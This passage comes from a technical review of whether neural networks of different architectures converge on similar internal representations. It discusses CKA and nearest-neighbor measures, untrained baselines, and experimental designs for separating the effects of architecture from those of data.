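They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia pictures and captions. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85.

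A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The models therefore agreed on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart those neighbors are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on neighbor relationships, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it isn't zero. Gröger and colleagues also acknowledge that finding no evidence of convergence with their method doesn't prove that convergence is absent.

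Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that chance explains the whole effect of width. They argue that a wider network has more room to keep its features nearly at right angles, so the features interfere less and the similarity tables really become more alike.

Each of the 204 pairs consists of a vision transformer and a transformer language model. The experiment varies size, training data and modality, but it can't show whether a recurrent network would have the same neighborhoods.

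### When the correction removes the trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the correction itself can make global agreement disappear. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair that matches best. If a larger model has one layer whose activations spread over very many directions, that layer raises the threshold for all the others.

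In the example above, a raw score of 0.40 became 0.20. Suppose a larger model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Its corrected score is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17, which is lower than the smaller model's even though its raw score is higher.

Shi and colleagues measured how the highest CKA over all layers changes with model size in four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between this CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models.

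| Family | Raw CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the trend in corrected CKA kept the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Their evidence has weaknesses too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so the trends for those two families could easily be due to chance. The team had also registered a prediction that the correction would lower the trend for Pythia by at least 0.10, but that prediction was wrong.

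A much smaller choice, whether to clip extreme activations, had an even larger effect. Huh and colleagues clip them and then scale each vector to length 1. With this preprocessing, CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ both rose with model size, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. Without the clipping, both fell with model size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. So even the nearest-neighbor trend, which had survived the correction of Gröger and colleagues, can reverse when the clipping is removed.

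### Who is near whom, and how near

Nearest-neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models share.

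All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. Under one setting, a 10 percent difference in length removed about 60 percent of a link's weight. With that setting, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the global score to 35 percent.

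A stricter rule has to lower the scores, but the trend with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this claim. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two models' trees shared. The global score therefore mostly measures local agreement. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but their agreement showed no clear trend with model size.

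The size of the collection also matters, because a nearest neighbor in a small collection may not be very similar. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be another vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. Measured over ten nearest neighbors, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

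When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 percent of inputs, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbors get closer to it as a collection grows. That is a good reason not to compare scores from collections of different sizes. But in their tests, the size of the fall also depended on which models were compared. When they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90 percent, while the overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed.

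The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported therefore probably reflects agreement about broad categories, with large differences in detail.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with untrained copies that had random weights. They gave all the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem.

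| | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbors | 0.435 | 0.592 |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar.

Random networks can reach a CKA of 0.864, so a high score is not evidence of learning. For example, a raw CKA of 0.8 between two trained transformers is not enough by itself to conclude that they converged on anything.

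Agreement among untrained networks doesn't show that trained models agree because of their shared architecture. Untrained networks might agree on which problems share many words, and trained ones on which problems have similar subjects. These are different kinds of agreement, so subtracting one score from the other makes no sense.

It also does not show that the transformer design causes the high score among untrained models, because all the models are transformers. They come from eight families (Qwen, SmolLM, Gemma, LLaMA, Phi, Mistral, OLMo and InternLM). With random weights, attention tends to spread fairly evenly over the text, so the last token's vector will contain a rough average of the earlier tokens. Problems with similar wording then get similar vectors.

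An untrained LSTM might do something similar in its own way. If untrained LSTMs and untrained transformers also scored around 0.86 with each other, the text would explain the agreement better than the architecture does. A much lower score would make Usama and Chang's explanation look a lot stronger.

The choice of problems may also have raised CKA. The 800 problems come from four benchmarks, each with its own format. If two networks recognized only the format and placed every problem at one of four equally spaced points, their CKA would be 1, even though neither could distinguish two problems from the same benchmark. Format alone can't explain the neighbor overlap. If each network's five neighbors were random picks from the 200 problems of one benchmark, only about 2.5 percent of them would match.

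Experiments on vision give the opposite result. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), trained image encoders had alignment scores 30 to 100 times higher than their untrained versions. Mahner and colleagues also found that an untrained network scored close to zero.

Untrained baselines are sensitive to preprocessing too. An earlier study found that an untrained network matched activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) better than a trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces that finding to a normalization convention that made the comparison mostly reflect how strongly each network responded to each image overall. An untrained baseline is useful only if it is tested with the same inputs, preprocessing and measure as the trained networks.

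### Do the tools favor agreement?

Interpretability researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely on transformers. Linear probes are older, and people have used them on many kinds of network. In current work on language models, researchers usually apply both tools to the residual stream, which probably raises the measured agreement between designs that have one.

A tool designed for transformers can also lower the measured agreement. If its settings suit transformers best, it may find worse features in another architecture, and the two networks will look less alike than they are. Wang and colleagues suspected something like this when RWKV matched a transformer slightly less well than Mamba did.

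Sparse autoencoders may raise agreement in another way. Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse features often align better across models than the activations they come from. They think this is because models share a set of attributes for each object, such as its color or shape, and differ mainly in how heavily they weight each one. That may be right, but the autoencoders keep only the strongest features for each input, so they could be discarding real differences between the networks. Subtracting the average vector and rescaling also raised alignment.

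Selecting components that people can interpret favors those that models share. Mahner and colleagues asked people to label what the photographs in each component had in common. People could not interpret 78 percent of the components least shared between models, compared with 4 percent of the most shared.

Suppose a network has 100 components of the most shared kind and 100 of the least shared kind. If a researcher discards those without a clear meaning, 96 of the most shared and 22 of the least shared remain. The most shared kind now makes up 81 percent of the total, up from 50, though the network hasn't changed. Yet the components specific to one model contributed just as much to that model's similarity table as the shared ones. Researchers who study only components with a clear meaning will probably overestimate how much networks have in common.

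Probes have a related problem, because they test only for properties that somebody thought of. If a researcher finds a property in transformers and then probes for it in Mamba, the result can show that Mamba shares the property, but not which properties Mamba has that transformers lack.

A probe can also find information that the network barely uses. Usama and Chang trained probes on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers.

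### Baselines for comparing architectures

A similarity score between two architectures means little without other scores to compare it with.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs, with the same search over layers | Agreement by chance, which grows with width and depth |
| Layers chosen in advance | A trend that the search over layers created or removed |
| Word counts, pixels or other simple summaries of the input | Agreement that needs no network |
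| Untrained networks of both architectures | Agreement that needs no learning |
| The same architecture with a new seed | Mistaking ordinary variation between runs for a difference between architectures |
| The same network with a retrained autoencoder | Mistaking errors of the tool for differences between networks |
| Several collection sizes and kinds of preprocessing | A result that depends on one setting |

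Mahner and colleagues come closer to this standard than most. They corrected for chance with shuffled images, and found that random noise, raw pixels and an untrained network all scored near the bottom of the scale. They also repeated the analysis on the same model to measure how well its components reappeared, which gave a median ceiling of 0.84. The median model scored 0.22, and the most widely shared component scored 0.54.

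They then compared 64 models trained on the same ImageNet classification task: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 3 hybrids and 6 MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. Architecture had no statistically significant effect on how much of a model's structure the others shared.

Training tasks seemed to matter more. When 25 networks with the same ResNet-50 design learned different visual tasks, all scored low, but those trained to recognize objects or scenes scored higher than those trained on simpler image-processing tasks.

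This is good evidence that familiar vision architectures differ little in this respect, but it isn't conclusive. Given the uncertainty, architecture could explain as much as 29 percent of the variation. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample favors systems suited to tasks that people find useful.

For a comparison between two architectures, the most useful summary is where the score falls between a floor and a ceiling:

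$$r = \frac{s_{\text{cross}} - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{seed}} - s_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{cross}}$ is the score between the architectures, $s_{\text{seed}}$ is the score between two runs of one architecture, and $s_{\text{floor}}$ is the score between untrained networks of the two architectures.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, features matched with an average correlation of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba and 0.76 between two Pythia models. If untrained networks scored 0.20, $r$ would be 0.96, and Mamba would share nearly all of what the two transformers learn in common. If they scored 0.70, $r$ would be 0.67, and Mamba would lack a third of that learned agreement.

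## What happens when architectures are chosen by experimenters instead of by survival?

Better baselines make a comparison fairer without changing which networks it includes. To find out how much selection and shared design matter, researchers have to study networks that wouldn't normally be available. They can draw architectures at random, add or remove the same component in several designs, or change the initial weights. Most experiments of this kind have compared the networks' performance, and only a few have examined their internal workings.

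### Drawing architectures at random

In *Is it Enough to Optimize CNN Architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) trained 500 convolutional networks from scratch on ImageNet and eight other image collections. All the networks had the same kind of first and last layers, with four stages between them. Each stage had four settings: the number of blocks, their width, and two settings for how a block divides up its channels. The researchers sampled these 16 settings at random and kept only networks that needed similar amounts of computation.

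They then ranked the 500 networks by their error on each dataset. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was the same as on ImageNet, and −1 means it was exactly reversed.

| Dataset | Number of classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 0.48 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 |
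| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | −0.10 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 |

The result for the concrete dataset means little, because almost every network had an error below 0.5 percent. But on the power line and natural scene datasets, the networks that did best on ImageNet tended to do worse than the others. The best ImageNet networks had at least 10 blocks in total, while the best networks for these two datasets had fewer than 10.

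Part of the reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. When Tuggener and colleagues compared each dataset with a version of ImageNet that had a similar number of classes, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51. For the power line dataset, it rose from −0.44 to 0.29.

Computer vision researchers relied heavily on ImageNet for about a decade, so most of the vision networks available for study are ones that did well on it. A different benchmark would have favored shallower networks. This is good evidence that the choice of benchmark affects which architectures survive, but the study measured only errors, so the architectures that do best on different datasets might still have similar features.

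All 500 networks consist of convolutional blocks with residual connections, so even a thorough study of their internals couldn't show what networks learn without these connections.

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, used three standard methods from graph theory to connect the parts of a network at random. Each node adds up its inputs with learned weights, applies a convolution, and sends the result to every node it connects to. Three networks from the best method, Watts–Strogatz, reached 79.0 to 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1 percent for ResNet-50, a hand-designed network that needs a similar amount of computation.

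So hand-designed wiring isn't necessary for good performance. But random wiring can easily recreate familiar components. Suppose node A sends its output $a$ to nodes B and C, and B, which has no other inputs, also sends its output to C. Then C receives

$$w_1\, a + w_2\, F(a),$$

where $F$ is the operation that B performs. This is a residual connection with adjustable weights. Watts–Strogatz graphs are highly clustered, which means that they contain many such triangles, so their success doesn't show that networks can do without shortcuts of this kind.

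Xie and colleagues write that their networks are not "prior free". They chose the type of convolution, the normalization, and the stages that shrink the image while adding channels. Networks generated by the same random method had similar accuracy, but accuracy sometimes differed clearly between methods. A random sample of architectures therefore supports a claim about the networks that a human-designed generator produces.

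### Comparing what the networks learn

*FlowGenesis* (2026) describes a way to compare the internals of networks whose structure organizes itself during training. The method runs two networks on the same 1,000 test examples and computes three scores. The first, CKA, compares their hidden activations. The second pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other and measures how similar their weights are. The third is the share of examples on which the networks predict the same class.

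Together, the scores can show whether networks that make the same predictions also work similarly inside. The comparisons cover different random seeds and starting sizes, but the same rules shape every network's structure. High similarity would therefore be evidence of universality among networks shaped by those rules, much like similarity between two copies of a transformer trained from different random seeds.

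*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architectural family is the main predictor of similarity among standard vision models. On photographs outside the models' training data, transformer-based models such as ViT, DINO and CLIP formed a tight group, and convolutional networks formed a looser one. Similarity between the two groups was consistently lower. This held for both CKA and Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one set of vectors fits another after a rotation.

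Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture, but they measured how much of a model's structure is shared with other models in general. Convolutional networks and transformers could score equally on this measure even if each model most resembled others in its own family.

The grouping could also have causes other than architecture, because nobody assigned training methods or data to these models at random. LLaVA, another model in the transformer group, takes its image encoder from CLIP, so the two models may be similar because they share weights. An experiment that changes one part of a network at a time avoids this problem.

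### Adding the same small layer to different designs

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, added one small component to transformers and several linear recurrent models. This component, which he named the Canon layer, mixes each token's vector $h_t$ with those of the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + w_0 \circ h_t + w_1 \circ h_{t-1} + w_2 \circ h_{t-2} + w_3 \circ h_{t-3}.$$

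The weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned, and $\circ$ multiplies matching coordinates. A Canon layer closely resembles the short convolution in Mamba. It can go before or inside the attention or recurrent layer, and before or inside the MLP. Using all four positions in every block increases the number of weights in a small transformer by less than half a percent.

Allen-Zhu trained models with 8 or 12 layers on artificial tasks. In one task, the text lists links between items in random order, such as A to C and C to B, and the model has to find the item a given number of steps away without writing down the steps in between. Gated linear attention (GLA), the simplest of the recurrent designs, could follow only one step without Canon layers but four with them. Canon layers also let the transformers follow two to four times as many steps.

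Mamba-2 did better than GLA, but the two performed about equally well once Mamba-2's built-in convolution was removed. An ordinary comparison would have made the state-space design look responsible for an advantage that came mostly from the convolution.

When every design had Canon layers, transformers could still follow two to four times as many steps as recurrent models, while recurrent models stored about 40 percent more facts per weight.

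The follow-up by Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested Canon layers at a much larger scale, with 64 models trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. GLA5 and GDN2, which are improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet, had the same amount of recurrent memory as Mamba-2, the same division of weights between layers, and the same training data in the same order. All three kept a built-in convolution, so the experiment measured the effect of adding Canon layers in the other three places. The scores are averages over 13 standard benchmarks.

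| Weights | Canon layers? | GLA5 | GDN2 | Mamba-2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | No | 56.9 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| 1.3 billion | Yes | 59.7 | 59.4 | 58.1 | 58.9 |
| 3 billion | No | 63.0 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | Yes | 64.2 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 63.8 |
| 8 billion | No | 67.6 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| 8 billion | Yes | 68.0 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 67.7 |

GDN2 led GLA5 by 0.4 to 1.1 points without Canon layers, but with them the two were never more than 0.3 points apart and had almost identical training loss. Adding a shared component made these two designs more alike.

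But this didn't happen across all four designs. The gap between the best and worst fell from 1.4 to 0.6 points at 3 billion weights, but it hardly changed at 8 billion and grew from 1.2 to 1.6 points at 1.3 billion, mainly because Mamba-2 gained from Canon layers only at 3 billion weights.

The match between GLA5 and GDN2 could also support universality. GDN2 differs from GLA5 mainly in its delta rule, which corrects what is already in memory instead of just adding to it. Allen-Zhu suggests that in practice the delta rule mostly learns to mix neighboring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. If so, two different mechanisms had learned much the same function before anyone gave them a shared component.

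### Equal scores, different abilities

Architectures with similar benchmark scores can still differ greatly. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers were right at least 99.5 percent of the time, while the recurrent models ranged from about 72 to 98 percent. With 2,000 tokens, the best recurrent model at 8 billion weights got 68 percent right, compared with more than 97 percent for both transformers of that size. Yet GLA5 and GDN2 with Canon layers beat both transformers on the standard benchmarks.

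Architectures can also get similar scores because the test is too noisy to separate them. In the 2025 experiments with real text, models had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Changing the random seed moved scores on standard benchmarks by 1 to 4 points, enough to hide most of the differences between architectures. The benefit of Canon layers for standard transformers became clear only with at least ten times as many tokens and better data.

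Neither of these studies looked at the models' internal features, but Arora and colleagues did for a very similar component, the short convolution Mamba needed to recall which number went with which letter. A convolution covering just one previous token was enough.

They also tested Based, a design that alternates short convolutions with a form of linear attention. Based stored each association at the second item of the pair, as a transformer does, whereas Mamba usually didn't. Based and Mamba both use short convolutions, so the presence of convolutions alone didn't determine the circuit. Their placement probably matters too, since Based puts them in separate layers.

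### Changing the starting weights

An architecture normally comes with a standard way of choosing random starting weights, so most comparisons of architectures test the two together. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, separated the two by learning the starting weights. They trained 430 models this way, covering MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

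Their method, a form of meta-learning, practices on many related tasks. For each one, the network takes a single training step from its starting weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \circ \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

The method then adjusts $\theta$ and the step sizes $\alpha$ so that the new weights $\theta'$ do well on further examples from the same task. After enough training, the network can often learn a new task of the same kind in one step.

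In the easiest experiment, the networks learned rules about objects, such as "red and large", from a few examples. When given ten examples as images, the four architectures reached 77.5 to 84.2 percent accuracy after 200 training steps from random starting weights. They reached 93.5 to 94.6 percent after one step from learned starting weights.

The results were less uniform on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The networks saw five examples of each of 20 characters and had to identify new examples of the same characters, so guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

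| Architecture | Random start | Learned start | Learned start, practice on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Anyone who required good performance from an ordinary random start would have rejected the transformer here, even though it can do the task well. Selecting for competence can therefore exclude a capable architecture because its usual starting weights don't suit the task.

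The LSTM remained far behind, so the gap between the best and worst architectures grew slightly, from 65 to 69 points. Excluding the LSTM, the gap fell from 62 to 20 points. The convolutional network lost much less accuracy than the others when its practice tasks covered only ancient alphabets, which suggests that architecture matters more when the practice tasks are less varied.

Learned starting weights failed badly on tasks unlike those used to learn them. The networks practiced finding remainders after division by 1 to 20, then had to learn the same operation for 21 to 40. Their average squared error was below 0.3 on familiar divisors but above 50 on new ones. With 100 examples of a new divisor, every architecture did better from random weights with ten training steps than from its learned start. Bencomo and colleagues also show an LSTM fitting curves like those it had practiced on, even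 when the data clearly supported a different curve.

The architectures performed alike partly because their starting weights already contained information from the same practice tasks. This similarity is more an effect of shared data than evidence that the architectures would find the same solution on their own. The study also measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether the networks became more alike internally.

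### Varying data and architecture together

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, come closest to separating the effects of design and data. They compared transformers and Mamba models trained on several text collections, using more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training. For each kind of model, they plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another. If two kinds of model fall on the same curve, models with equal loss on the first dataset also have equal loss on the second, regardless of kind.

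Changing the training text moved these curves substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, and switching between a transformer and Mamba had very little effect. The researchers couldn't feasibly train every combination of text, tokenizer and architecture, so they compared models that differed in one and matched in the other two.

This is good evidence that data matters more than architecture for these losses. But the test tasks mostly cover knowledge and common sense, and Allen-Zhu found that recurrent models can match transformers on such tasks yet be much worse at finding information in a text. Mamba and the transformer also both have a residual stream, so the study can't show whether that shared component is part of the reason the curves are close.

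Simon and colleagues raise the possibility that a trained network's internal structure mainly reflects the structure of its data. If so, researchers who study networks may largely be studying the data. A test would have to vary both the data and the components that most modern designs share, then compare the networks' internal structures.

### A study that could separate design from data

Such a study should start by stating its population. For example, it could cover every 12-layer language model that uses attention, Gated DeltaNet or LSTM cells, with or without residual connections and with or without short convolutions. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 architectures. Training each on two text collections with three random seeds takes 72 runs.

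The researchers would train all 12 architectures, including those they expect to fail, and make the same number of attempts to find a good training recipe for each. Allen-Zhu reports that a small synthetic run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours. At that rate, 72 runs would take about 700 to 9,000 GPU-hours before any tuning, while one of his 8-billion-weight runs took about 40,000.

They would then measure how similar the networks are inside, on a scale where 0 is the score of untrained networks and 1 is the score of two runs of the same architecture. Suppose that pairs of networks with different ways of exchanging information between tokens, such as attention and LSTM cells, had these average scores. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

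| Which networks have residual connections? | Same training text | Different training text |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Only one | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.35 |

In the full table, two popular models trained on similar text score 0.80. Removing residual connections from both networks lowers the score by 0.20, training them on different text lowers it by 0.25, and making both changes lowers it to 0.35. Someone who made only the first comparison might call the networks nearly universal.

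The 0.20 is manufactured agreement, because it disappears without the shared component. The remaining 0.35 could come from the task of predicting text or from other things the networks share, such as the tokenizer or the English language.

Pairs in which only one network has residual connections score 0.30 below pairs in which both do, but part of that drop comes from the mismatch between the two designs. Pairs in which neither network has residual connections avoid this mismatch, so they are important to include.

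The two effects might not simply add together. If pairs without residual connections scored 0.35 whether or not they shared training text, sharing text would matter only for networks with these connections. The effect of the data would then depend on the architecture, and a study that changed only one thing at a time could easily miss this.

### Matching on loss can bring selection back

A network may lack a property because it predicts text badly, so it makes sense to compare networks with the same loss. But this excludes networks that never reach the chosen loss, and they may differ from the rest in that property.

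Suppose researchers train 100 networks with residual connections and 100 without, and check whether a linear probe can read a number's last digit from each. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | With residual connections | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 100 | 100 |
| Last digit readable | 90 | 40 |
| Networks that reach the target loss | 100 | 36 |
| Last digit readable among these | 90 (90%) | 30 (83%) |

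Residual connections raise the share of networks with readable digits by 50 percentage points across all the networks, but the difference is only 7 points among those that reach the target loss. Most of the networks without readable digits also fail to reach the target, so the second comparison excludes them.

The 50-point difference is the whole effect of adding residual connections, including any benefit from easier training. The 7-point difference is between networks that predict text equally well, but most networks without residual connections failed to reach that level, so the ones compared are unusual. A study should report both differences and the number of failures. It could also try to make the failed designs work, perhaps with learned starting weights, and test whether they then have the property.

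Researchers could instead stop the better networks early, when their loss equals that of the weaker ones. This keeps more of the weaker networks in the comparison, but it pairs partly trained networks with fully trained ones, and some properties appear only late in training.

Matching networks is harder still when they were trained on different text, because each has an advantage on the kind it was trained on. It would be fairer to match them on a third collection of text that neither has seen. Even then, networks with the same average loss could still differ at a particular skill, such as finding a birth year in a long passage.

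### Predicting a new architecture

The strictest test would be to predict the result for an architecture that was not used in the estimates. The researchers could list several other designs and choose one at random before seeing any results. For example, they might choose the GRU and train it without residual connections, on the same text as an attention network that also lacks them.

The invented table predicts a similarity score of about 0.60 for this pair. If agreement didn't depend on residual connections, the score should be about 0.80, the same as for popular designs. The researchers would publish both predictions, with a margin of error, before measuring anything. A score of 0.58 would support the idea that residual connections produce part of the agreement. A score of 0.30 would count against both predictions and suggest that results from the original 12 architectures don't extend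 even to a close relative of the LSTM.
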